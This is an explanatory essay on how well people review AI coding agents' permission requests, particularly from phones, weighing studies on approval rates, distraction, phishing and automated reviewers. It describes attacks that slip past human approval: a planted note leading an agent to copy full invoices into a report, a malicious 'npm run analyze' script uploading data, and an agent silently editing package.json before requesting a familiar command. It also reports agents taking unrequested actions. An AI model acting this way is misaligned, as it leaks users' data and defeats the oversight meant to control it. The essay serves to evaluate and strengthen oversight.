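Most people may miss an attack if they are not looking for one. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with AI agents on ordinary tasks without knowing that the study was about security. When the researchers had compromised the agent, only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. An alert that interrupted them raised this to 25%, and IT professionals did no better than others. The researchers measured whether people noticed something odd in an agent's work, which may be harder than recognising a dangerous command in an approval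 box.

Sometimes the approval request leaves out the information a person would need to spot the danger. In a scenario from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so even a careful reading of the request would not reveal the problem.

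They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and gave different groups different amounts of information:

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
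| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People who saw only the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though unsafe requests were as common as safe ones. Better information cut that share by more than half and roughly doubled the time each decision took. Each group had only 20 people, and the difference between the two fullest displays could be due to chance. The volunteers judged office tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to code.

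Another experiment complicates the explanation based on rarity. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action by hand blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, close to the game's result.

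In another group, software approved eight of the necessary actions and left people to answer the other ten requests, including all seven that went too far. People blocked only 53.9% of the excessive actions, even though these now made up 70% of the requests they saw. If people simply became more alert as problems became more common, they should have done better. They may not have realised how much the share of excessive requests had risen.

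A user might also defend some of those approvals. Of the people asked to approve every action by hand, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as overreach, though most people would find the phone call helpful.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. It also concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful person would approve nearly every request too if nearly all of them were harmless.

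Take 1,000 requests, of which two are dangerous. These four imaginary reviewers would have almost the same approval rate:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Careful but fussy | 2 | 28 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Refuses the wrong ones | 0 | 30 | 97.0% | 0% |
| Never reads anything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

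The two reviewers with a 97% approval rate have opposite catch rates, and the reviewer who makes no mistakes approves more requests than either of them, so approval rates don't show who catches dangerous requests. Measuring that requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and the usual way is to plant some. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could regularly insert known cases to check their specialists' work, and Mitchell and colleagues similarly want companies to plant errors for the people who supervise agents.

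Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic cites as further evidence that they approve commands reflexively. The figure shows that users are willing to say no, but there is no reason to expect them to reject routine commands as often. A plan sets the direction of the work, and users may have their own view of that, with several reasonable options to choose from.

A rising approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people reviewing code changes that AI agents proposed to public projects during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for changes written by people did not rise over the same months.

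Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also cut back most on comments. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved, and they would then be right to approve more of it. The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality and could not rule out an improvement.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

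Developers' own accounts suggest that many approve some actions with little thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September about their recent work for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). About four in five used Claude Code and half used Codex. The researchers recruited them through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site for paid research participants.

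The researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people finished suspiciously fast. One rejected submission had an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests a chatbot wrote it. Such strict screening may also have removed some genuine developers.

Respondents who carefully reviewed agents' code were apparently not much more careful about approving their commands. Just over half of respondents (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of those who reviewed code less carefully. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

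The 61% includes every developer who often approved at least one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. For any single type, the share was lower, ranging from 21% of all respondents for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues do not treat these approvals as mistakes, since quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar and low-risk. The figures also depend on what developers remember and are willing to admit.

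Among survey respondents who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show what causes the gap, but it gives little reason to expect that warning developers about the risks would be enough to make them review actions carefully.

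About 65% of developers had stepped in on their own initiative because the agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% who had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This fits the earlier evidence that people contribute more by directing the agent than by approving or rejecting its commands.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the most sensitive types of action without close review: reading secrets, using private data, changing live systems and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. A request to run a command often has no such preview, so the developer has to work out from the command's text what it would change.

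## What changes on a small screen, away from the code

No published study appears to have tested how well people review code or approve an agent's commands on a phone. Salerno, Gao and colleagues wrote in *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) that nobody had yet studied how developers understand and answer individual permission requests while a coding agent works. The evidence about phones is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from experiments in which people read articles or received phishing messages.

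Away from the desk, a user approving a command may see less text on the screen and need more effort to open another file or run a check. They may also be doing something else at the same time, and the request may arrive on a device where people habitually clear notifications. These differences don't always occur together. Someone reading a request on a phone at a quiet kitchen table may have no distractions, and a developer at a desk may be distracted by a video meeting in another window.

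### Less text at once

The best-known evidence against small screens is a 2011 study in which Singh and colleagues at the University of Alberta had 50 people read the privacy policies of ten popular websites on a desktop-sized or an iPhone-sized screen. They measured understanding with a cloze test, in which readers fill in words removed from a text. Nielsen and Budiu, in *Tips for Writing Content For Mobile Users*, report average scores of 39.18% on the larger screen and 18.93% on the smaller one.

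The participants were in a laboratory, with no traffic or conversation to distract them, so Nielsen and Budiu attribute the whole gap to screen size. They explain that readers on a small screen have to remember whatever has scrolled out of view. Scrolling back to check takes time and attention, and readers then have to find their place again.

Later work found much less of a problem. In 2016 the consulting firm Nielsen Norman Group had people read half of a set of articles on a computer and half on a phone. Comprehension was about the same on both devices, for easy articles of 400 words and for harder ones of 990. The researchers had expected phones to do worse and checked their tests for flaws, according to Ward in *A reason to reconsider students’ mobile reading*. The phone's only disadvantage was slower reading, which applied to the hard passages, according to Information Today's *Reading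 mobile content*.

Phone screens had improved by then, and people had more practice with them. The articles were also shorter than some privacy policies (Facebook's was 5,789 words), so the 2016 result does not show that people can follow a very long text on a phone.

Reviews of many experiments also point to a small effect, although they mostly compare screens with paper. *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper* (Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues, 2024) found that people understood slightly less on handheld devices such as tablets than on paper, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Two earlier reviews had found no significant difference between handheld devices and computers, but included few studies of handheld devices.

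A command is rarely longer than a line or two. If the app shows the whole command, these studies give little reason to think that a small screen alone will stop a developer from understanding it.

On a phone, a diff is harder to read than an article. Readers mostly go through an article from top to bottom, but to understand a code change they often have to jump between the changed line, the function it calls and the other places that use that function. Each jump means more scrolling and more to remember on a small screen. Even at a desk, code reviewers struggle most with understanding the change, according to earlier research that Wu and colleagues cite.

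*Design Space of Programming Tools on Mobile Touchscreen Devices* (2017) gives a more hopeful view. Programmers who maintain software spend more time reading code than writing it, and touchscreens are better suited to reading. But this argument depends on the tools having aids such as coloured and indented code, search, and diagrams of which parts of a program call each other. The paper proposes these aids as design ideas and does not report how well people understand code with them.

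The three changed lines in the theatre's refund fix fit easily on a phone, but to judge them the developer also needs to know whether the code for gift vouchers uses the same date calculation. At a desk, the developer could search the project for every place that uses it, but on the bus they can open files one at a time or ask Codex.

### When the evidence is one step away

A phishing exercise from November 2022 comes closest to separating the effect of the phone from the effect of missing information. In *What You See is Not What You Get*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2023) worked with a large organisation that sent a fake security notice to 12,639 staff email addresses. Everyone received the same text, but the researchers randomly varied whether the link appeared as the full web address, a button reading "Release held emails" or linked text with the same words.

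| What the email showed | Clicked on a computer | Clicked on a mobile device |
|---|---|---|
| The full web address | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| A button | 10.9% | 20.2% |
| Linked words | 18.5% | 26.9% |

(The percentages are shares of the people who opened the email.)

People on phones did as well as people at computers when the suspicious address was visible, but they clicked more often when it was hidden. A computer user can reveal a hidden address by resting the pointer on the link. A phone user has to press and hold the link, which fewer people know how to do and which risks opening it by accident.

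The researchers could not record who checked the address, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. People also chose their own device, and those who read work email on a phone may differ from those who don't. For nearly half the records, the researchers couldn't tell which device someone had used.

An approval request on a phone often hides evidence in the same way. OpenAI's app lets the user look at diffs, test results and terminal output, but the user has to find them. Based on Zhuo and colleagues' results, users will probably read what the request displays with reasonable care, but give anything behind another tap less attention than they would at a desk.

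How much oversight a developer loses on a phone depends on how much they would have checked at a computer. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 software practitioners, 73.9% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, 67.0% looked at its logs or displayed reasoning, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check its work. These checks are easier with several windows open. One interviewee gets suspicious and steps in when an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. That developer would want to look at the diff before answering an approval request on a phone, too.

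Others look at very little before they approve, even at a desk. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully and 33.6% said they skimmed. Some said they looked at only one part, with 31.8% checking the file that the request named and 25.2% concentrating on the command or title. One in five approved by default. Someone who reads only the command at a desk can read the same command on a phone, so careful reviewers lose the most by moving to a phone.

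The developer's preparation before leaving the desk also matters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight as a set of practices that starts with configuring the agent and planning the work, and continues through checking the results. A developer who read the refund code in the morning and told Codex which files to leave alone can use some of that knowledge to answer a request on the bus. Someone who started the task from the phone, in a project they have not opened for months, has much less knowledge to draw on.

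### A script called "analyze"

Suppose the theatre's booking page loads slowly, and Codex asks to run `npm run analyze`. Many websites use npm to install libraries and run scripts. npm looks up the label "analyze" in a file called `package.json` and executes whatever command is written next to it. That command could measure the size of the page or upload the customer list.

By default, Codex could edit `package.json` and run the script inside the sandbox without asking. If the script tried to upload anything, the sandbox would block the connection, and Codex might then ask to run it again with network access. The developer would see a request to give a familiar tool internet access, which is not unusual.

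| What the approver must know | What the phone can show | What the desk adds |
|---|---|---|
| Which command would run | `npm run analyze`, and perhaps a reason | Nothing |
| What the script contains | `package.json`, if the developer opens it, or an earlier message in the thread | The file open next to the request |
| Who last changed the script | The diff, if Codex changed it during this task | The project's full history in Git |
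| Which other programs it starts | One source file at a time | A search through the project and its libraries |
| What it sends, and where | An address, if the script or the request names one | A trial run in a container with no network |
| Whether the task needs it | Codex's own explanation | A chance to measure the page with a trusted tool |

The desk has a clear advantage in every row except the first, but only for people who use what it offers. In Wauters' browser game, the threat players missed most often was a malicious `npm run analyze`. The script ran a real analysis tool and then sent the report to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, although the agent's log, just above the request, showed what the script contained.

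Players also often approved two other scripts with ordinary names, `npm run setup` (48.0% of the time) and `npm run deploy` (44.9%). Across all three scripts, they missed 52.5% of the threats, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that steal data or run an outsider's code.

Wauters does not separate the results by device, and some people may have played on phones. But the script's contents were already on the screen. A larger one would not have helped players who didn't read them, or who read them without noticing the upload. (The clock probably made this worse, since reading the log used up playing time.)

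A familiar label can still mislead people who are experienced with computers. Before their main exercise, Zhuo and colleagues tested a fake email on the organisation's own IT staff. Three of the 79 people who opened the email clicked the link when it showed its real, unfamiliar address, compared with 11 of 56 when the visible text looked like one of the organisation's own web addresses. The text of an approval request can also mislead, even when every word the user sees is accurate.

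A commenter whom Wauters quotes, dns_snek, objects to approving such commands by name. An agent could change `package.json`, or a file that the script uses, without asking, and then request permission to run a command that looks unchanged. A developer who opened `package.json` would catch a change to the script itself. But they would catch a change in a library several files away only by following the whole chain of files, which few people would do on a phone and probably not many would do at a desk.

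### Attention divided between the request and the bus

Distraction has a larger measured effect on reading than screen size does. *Distractions in digital reading*, a meta-analysis from November 2025, combines experiments on reading with and without distractions. Distraction lowered comprehension on computers by an average of 0.75 standard deviations, enough to put a typical distracted reader below about three quarters of undistracted ones. The drop on paper was 0.61 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance.

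That comparison covers only computers and paper, but if distraction does similar harm on both, it probably does on a phone too. The phone matters mainly because people carry it into places where they are already busy. But a developer at a desk can be just as distracted, and some readers in Nielsen Norman Group's study said they preferred their phones because the phones helped block out distractions.

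These experiments measured reading comprehension, but approving a command also requires judging what an automated system is doing. Wu and colleagues cite older research in which people monitored automation less closely when busy with other tasks. Someone who gets a request on the bus may also be watching for their stop, reading other messages or talking to someone.

The developer may also have lost track of the work. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found an agent easier to understand when they could follow its work, and hard to understand when they saw only the final result. Another approved an action, and the agent did something they didn't expect. The thread on the phone contains much of the history, but catching up takes longer than answering the approval request.

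A developer can leave a Codex request until they have finished their conversation or got off the bus. The danger is that the request looks quick to answer, so they may not wait.

### Do people click more carelessly on phones?

People seem to go through messages faster on phones, but they don't always make worse decisions. Liao and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University published two experiments in November 2023. In the first, 116 online workers used either a phone or a computer to look at ordinary emails, spam and pictures with misleading signs. The phone users were faster but otherwise differed little from the computer users. In the second, 241 students saw fake news and phishing emails. New Atlas reports that students on phones spent less time on the phishing emails, but students on computers were more likely to click the malicious links.

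Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people reading email on a computer are in "work mode" and more willing to explore. Students who used their phones most habitually were less suspicious of the phishing emails, especially when they read them on a phone.

*Device and risk-avoidance behavior in the context of cybersecurity phishing attacks* (2025), by Ilany-Tzur and Fink, makes a stronger case for phones. They examined about 500,000 web address requests from household networks during a week in 2020 and found that mobile devices were less likely to visit unsafe addresses. This could simply reflect what people use each device for, so they also ran two experiments with randomly assigned devices.

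A message resembling a phishing attempt interrupted participants during an online task. According to IT Brew (2025), phone users were 2.67 times as likely as computer users to avoid the link in the first experiment and 4.43 times as likely in the second. These figures are probably odds ratios, since a probability ratio of 4.43 would mean that fewer than a quarter of computer users avoided the link. The difference appeared for lower-risk links; when a link looked highly risky, people on both devices were about equally cautious.

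This seems to contradict Zhuo and colleagues, whose phone users clicked hidden links more often. The results may differ because people had different reasons to respond to the messages. Zhuo and colleagues' email looked like a routine notice about the recipient's own work, while the pop-up interrupted an unrelated task. An approval request is more like the work notice, because the developer started the task, expects questions about it and wants it finished.

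Other research is also mixed. *Living at the speed of mobile* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people spent less time on each news post on a phone, but were about as likely to want to open or share the story. *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era* reports two experiments on whether American adults could recognise advertising that looks like news. People who were more motivated to think about what they read recognised it more often, but motivation did not make up for the extra effort that a phone required. This suggests that telling developers to concentrate may not be enough.

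These studies suggest that the effect of responding quickly depends on which response is quickest, though none of them measured how people clear notifications. The easiest response to a phishing email is usually to ignore or delete it, which is safe. Swiping away a Codex notification should also be safe, since the command stays on hold until the user answers.

Once the developer has opened the request, approving it is the quickest way to clear it, since refusing takes more effort. The caution that Ilany-Tzur and Fink found took the form of not clicking, so here it may show up as requests that wait for hours rather than as refusals. An "approve" button inside the notification itself would remove that protection, because the user could approve the command almost as easily as dismiss the notification.

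### Sign-in requests on phones

The closest precedent for phone approvals is the sign-in request, which many companies use to protect staff accounts. After a person types their password on a laptop, their phone shows a prompt to confirm that they are trying to sign in, and they tap "approve" or "deny". This is meant to stop a thief who has the password but not the phone.

Attackers discovered that they could get a login approved by sending requests to someone's phone repeatedly. In September 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent a request to the contractor's phone. According to Uber, the contractor eventually accepted one, and the attacker got in.

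People accept sign-ins they did not start for several reasons. The requests may arrive late at night and keep coming. Office programs sometimes ask users to sign in again for no obvious reason, so an unexpected request can look routine. The attacker may call or send a message, pretending to be from the IT department, and say that accepting will fix the problem. With only two buttons on the screen, some people probably hit the wrong one.

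Number matching makes this harder. The sign-in page displays a short number, and the person has to type it into the phone before they can approve. Somebody who did not start the sign-in cannot see the number, so they cannot approve it by accident or to stop the interruptions. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for these requests in its Authenticator app in May 2023. Number matching does not stop every attack, since a caller posing as the IT department can read out the number, and a fake sign-in page can display it.

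Number matching works because people already know whether they started a sign-in, and matching the number confirms that they are looking at the sign-in page. They don't have to understand how the login system works or investigate anything.

For a Codex command, the answer to that question is nearly always yes, because the developer did start the refund task and the request does come from their own Mac. They have to decide whether this step is safe, which may depend on a script they have not read. If the Mac displayed a number for them to type into the phone, it would prove only that they were near the Mac, where they could have approved the command anyway.

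The two kinds of request also differ in how often people should say yes. Someone who receives a sign-in request while eating dinner can refuse it without losing anything. Codex's requests arrive while the user is doing something else, and most are harmless, so an unexpected one is little reason for suspicion. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63.6% said they looked more closely at unexpected requests, but on a phone that habit helps only if the developer still remembers what to expect.

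Sign-in requests were too easy to approve with a single tap, so sign-in systems added a step that takes seconds and that usually only the right person can complete. A similar step for commands would have to depend on having read the request, such as choosing which server the script would contact.

### The case for a short request

A small screen can also be an advantage, because it forces designers to decide what the user most needs to see. A developer on a bus may read three clear sentences more carefully than a developer at a desk reads a hundred lines of log. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, a review of research on why people fall for online fraud, cites experiments in which small screens with text encouraged careful thinking, while large screens with video encouraged snap judgements. It also describes findings that phones made people more vulnerable,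 partly by strengthening their habits.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives better support for short summaries. People who saw the facts arranged to show the consequence approved fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the full log and answered more comprehension questions correctly (81.7% versus 76.7%), though both differences could be due to chance.

The arranged version was less helpful when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. They rated the mental workload of the arranged version at 43.0, about the same as the log (44.3) and far above a short description of the action (27.3). Shortening a request to make it easier to read may therefore remove information people need to judge it.

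Nielsen and Budiu advise designers to put essential content on a phone's first screen and the rest on later screens. An approval request would have to show whatever makes the command dangerous on the first screen, because Zhuo and colleagues' results suggest that people on phones are less likely to look for it on later ones.

Software would have to work out what that is, and could get it wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could make people trust a request they should refuse. In their system, the summary comes from a separate program that records what the agent did and never relies on the agent's own account. In a test on 120 prohibited actions, this program flagged 107, marked 6 as having too little evidence to judge, and missed 7.

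They compared displays rather than devices, so it is unclear whether their summaries would work as well on a phone. But the important fact about the malicious script is short enough to fit on a phone screen. The developer on the bus would learn more from a request that read "this sends a report about your website's code to an outside server" than from `npm run analyze`, and would not have to find the upload in a log.

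## Is phone approval better than what people do without it?

Even a clearly worded approval request on a phone is useful only if it improves on what the developer would have done without it. Without phone approval, a theatre developer who leaves for the bus with Codex halfway through a task could let it wait at the next request, write a broad standing rule, switch to full access or turn on Auto-review.

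Approving commands from a phone mainly saves time compared with waiting until you're back at your computer. Compared with giving Codex full access, it keeps the sandbox and adds a human check, even if a hurried one. It also replaces Auto-review, which catches most dangerous commands in its makers' tests, with a person who may be distracted.

OpenAI presents phone approval as a replacement for waiting, and waiting does waste a lot of working time. In the company's snapshot of its own use, about one action in fourteen needed approval, so an agent left alone would stop after about fourteen actions on average. A developer who went out for three hours might get only a few minutes of work from it. Trębacz and colleagues write that restrictions like these often make long background sessions impossible.

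The developer could also spend a few minutes on the settings before leaving. OpenAI advises people who get too many requests for mundane actions to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a narrow set of folders where Codex may write. This removes harmless requests without allowing every command that begins with `python`.

### What people choose

Many people choose riskier settings that let commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

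Not all of the behavior in these figures is reckless. The 25% is a share of sessions, so someone who starts ten a day is counted ten times, and some of the sessions probably run inside containers. The 62% includes people who silenced the prompt once, for a harmless test command.

The rules are more worrying. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as `python` or `node`, which it considers nearly the same thing. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a dangerously broad one, and in the second, about 24% of active users have such a rule.

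OpenAI has published less. Trębacz and colleagues reported that a "sizable minority" of its own users had a `python` rule, but gave no percentage for them or for users with full access. They also reported that by late April, sessions using Auto-review accounted for most of the text that models processed for Codex's desktop app inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes Auto-review as the company's way of handling requests that cross the sandbox boundary. Use of Auto-review at other companies may differ, because OpenAI's staff had unusual access to the feature and the people who built it.

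People don't seem to start out wanting broad permissions. In Yan's experiment with everyday tasks, 35 people set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for 10.

Those people had not yet answered any prompts, and developers who have answered hundreds feel differently. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster, and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. But 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked every time. Without phone approval, their agents would probably have to wait until they returned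 to their computers.

People with Yan's rules also blocked a smaller share of the agent's excessive actions than people who approved everything by hand, about 40% compared with 59.6%. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in the group with rules, users had approved 133 at an "ask" prompt. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but Yan found no reliable time saving after counting the time spent writing them.

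It is unclear whether phone approval draws people away from workarounds. Anthropic had offered it since February, but in June the share of users with a rule for shell commands was still growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The share might have grown faster without phone approval, and many of these users may never have tried it.

Phone approval doesn't cover commands that a rule already allows, because Codex doesn't send a request for them. A developer whose rules allow `python` commands could pair a phone, believe they were supervising Codex well and never see the riskiest commands. Auto-review has the same gap. Claude Code's auto mode addresses it by suspending the broadest rules while the mode is on, although Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will never be complete.

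### Did manual approval cause more harm?

In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, harm occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, which seems to favour replacing human approvers with software. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code). It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

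The two percentages are the shares of sessions with harm of 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. The share was 2.6 times as high in manual sessions as in auto mode sessions, and Anthropic found a gap at every severity level. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it graded, so readers can't work out how much of the gap could be due to chance.

A larger problem is that the sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The published percentages would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, which may well have been similar. If they were, this problem disappears.

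The two groups probably did different work. Auto mode was optional in May and June, and Anthropic had warned that it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice kept manual approval for live systems, where an agent can do the most serious damage. This would raise the manual figure even if people and software judged commands equally well.

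The users' experience may also differ. Anthropic had found that experienced users approve less by hand, and if they also chose auto mode more often, they may have given clearer instructions. But auto mode is meant for longer stretches of work, and a longer session gives an agent more chances to do harm, which would make the 2.4% more impressive. Anthropic does not report matching the sessions by task, length or the user's experience.

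A harmful command in a manual session may also have run without anyone seeing it. Many users had broad rules that let commands run without a prompt in manual mode, whereas auto mode would have sent the same commands to its classifier. Some of the 6.3% may therefore come from these rules rather than from careless approvals.

The comparison also leaves out bypass mode, which switches off every prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how often sessions in that mode go wrong, which would be useful to people who would otherwise use it.

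### What 720 requests would cost

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the alternative. Take the 720 requests from OpenAI's snapshot and suppose that five are dangerous. Each answer takes 15 seconds, so answering all of them takes three hours. (Yan's participants needed about 8 seconds per action, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 16 to 39 seconds.)

The calculation assumes that people catch either 13.6% of dangerous requests, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, or 66.3%, the rate in Wauters' game. It assumes that software catches 89%, as auto mode did on the commands in Anthropic's experiment. For now, it also assumes that people do as well on a phone as at a desk. The broad rule covers half of all requests, including half of the dangerous ones, while the narrow settings remove half of the harmless requests and none of the dangerous ones.

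| Arrangement | Dangerous actions let through, if people catch 13.6% | If people catch 66.3% | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then answer at the desk | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3 hours |
| Answer on the phone | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3 hours |
| Narrow settings, then answer the rest at the desk | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 hours |
| Broad rule, then answer the rest at the desk | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 hours |
| Full access | 5.0 | 5.0 | None |
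| Automated reviewer | 0.6 | 0.6 | Under a minute |

The last row allows for the three times in OpenAI's snapshot when Codex stopped to ask the user.

At the lower catch rate, the developer spends three hours answering approval requests and stops fewer than one dangerous action, or about one every four and a half hours. Understandably, people give up and choose full access. At the higher rate, stopping each dangerous action takes about 54 minutes, which is well worth it if the action would have leaked the theatre's customer list.

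Nobody has measured the catch rate for phone approval, so this table shows the catch rate at which it would let through as many dangerous actions as each alternative. If the actual rate is higher, phone approval is safer.

| Alternative | Phone catch rate needed, if people catch 13.6% at a desk | If people catch 66.3% at a desk |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 0% | 0% |
| Broad rule for half the requests | 6.8% | 33.2% |
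| Waiting for the desk | 13.6% | 66.3% |
| Automated reviewer | 89% | 89% |

Phone approval is safer than full access if the person catches even an occasional dangerous command. It is safer than the broad rule if the person does at least half as well on the phone as at the desk. But to be safer than the automated reviewer, the person would have to do much better on the phone than people have done in any of these tests.

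The software's 89% catch rate is also uncertain. If it caught 83%, as auto mode did with overeager actions in Anthropic's first evaluation, 0.9 of the five would get through. If it caught 7%, as Codex's reviewer did in Yang and colleagues' test with unstated limits, about 4.7 would get through, and a person who caught one in ten would do better. If the user stated the limits, between 1.0 and 1.3 would get through, so typing one sentence could matter more than whether the user approves commands from a phone or at a desk.

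If all 720 requests came in one session and attention declined as it did among Anthropic's testers, fatigue would lower the average catch rate for phone approval to about 6%. Spreading the requests over several days might help if attention recovers in between, which the experiment did not test.

These sums are only a guide, because they combine rates from different products and tests, and the number of dangerous requests, five, is an assumption. They also count every dangerous action as equally bad and ignore harmless commands that a reviewer wrongly refuses.

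The comparison understates the risk of full access in particular. Turning off the sandbox also removes its limits on the other 9,280 actions in OpenAI's snapshot, some of which may have been harmless only because the sandbox confined them. If that were true of one in a thousand, full access would allow about nine more harmful actions, nearly twice as many as the five in the table. For someone who would otherwise use full access, keeping the sandbox could prevent more harm than reading the requests does.

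### Does the phone lead to more unattended work?

Phone approval could also lead people to give agents more work. A developer who once waited for a free afternoon at their desk might start a task on the way out, because they can answer requests from the bus. Even if each task is no riskier than before, running more of them could increase the total risk.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, it would take only about 16% more work for phone approval to let through as many dangerous actions as full access did with the original amount. At 66.3%, it would take about three times as much work. (The developer would also get more done, so this isn't simply a loss.)

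People started running agents for longer around the time the phone feature arrived. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed Codex usage for OpenAI and added up how long each user's agents ran per day. At the 99th percentile, daily runtime rose during the spring by about 25% among users in organisations and about 50% among individuals. Among OpenAI staff, the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88% between 7 April and mid-June, to about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once.

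OpenAI launched the phone preview on 14 May, in the middle of that period, but the published figures don't separate phone users from everyone else. The number of Codex users also grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year, and they were giving it harder tasks. Any of these changes could have lengthened the heaviest users' days.

Faster answers could also raise the runtime that Johnston and colleagues measured without the agent doing any extra work. They counted pauses of up to 30 minutes but removed longer ones, which often occur when an agent is waiting for the user. If the theatre's developer answers from the bus after ten minutes, those ten minutes may count as runtime, but if the developer answers three hours later at home, none of the wait counts.

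Most people were not supervising many agents at once, either. In the week before 11 June, 67.4% of users in organisations and 63.9% of individuals never had two Codex tasks running at the same time. Among OpenAI's staff, 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* examines supervision more directly, using records of Claude Code activity. In 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, a person was involved for at most 30% of the time. But the researchers counted a turn as over whenever a person stepped in, so long turns were bound to show little involvement. Some agents also ran for hours because they were waiting for automated tests. The records do not show whether people used phones.

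Comparing the same people before and after they paired a phone would be more informative. OpenAI could check whether they started more tasks and whether they used full access less, but it has published neither figure.

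## Which decisions can be made well from a phone?

A phone suits some of Codex's questions much better than others, depending mostly on whether the developer can undo a wrong answer and how much of the code they must know to answer correctly. Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at set points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because people cannot approve every step of a long task.

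| Decision | Undoing a wrong answer | What the developer must know | On a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a factual question | Usually easy until the change goes live | The fact | Good |
| Choosing between two approaches | Usually easy, though it wastes some work | The goal, and what each approach gives up | Good |
| Approving one command | Depends on the command | What it runs and what it can reach | Good for familiar commands that can reach little |
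| Accepting a diff | Easy in the project, harder on the live site | The changed lines and the code that depends on them | Good for small changes, before publication |
| Granting a standing rule | Easy to delete the rule, but not to undo what ran under it | Every command that could begin that way | Poor |

Choosing an approach can be riskier than it looks. If one approach keeps old booking records and the other deletes them, the developer is deciding whether to delete them. The choice also leaves the later commands unchecked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details, such as a sensible deletion in the wrong folder.

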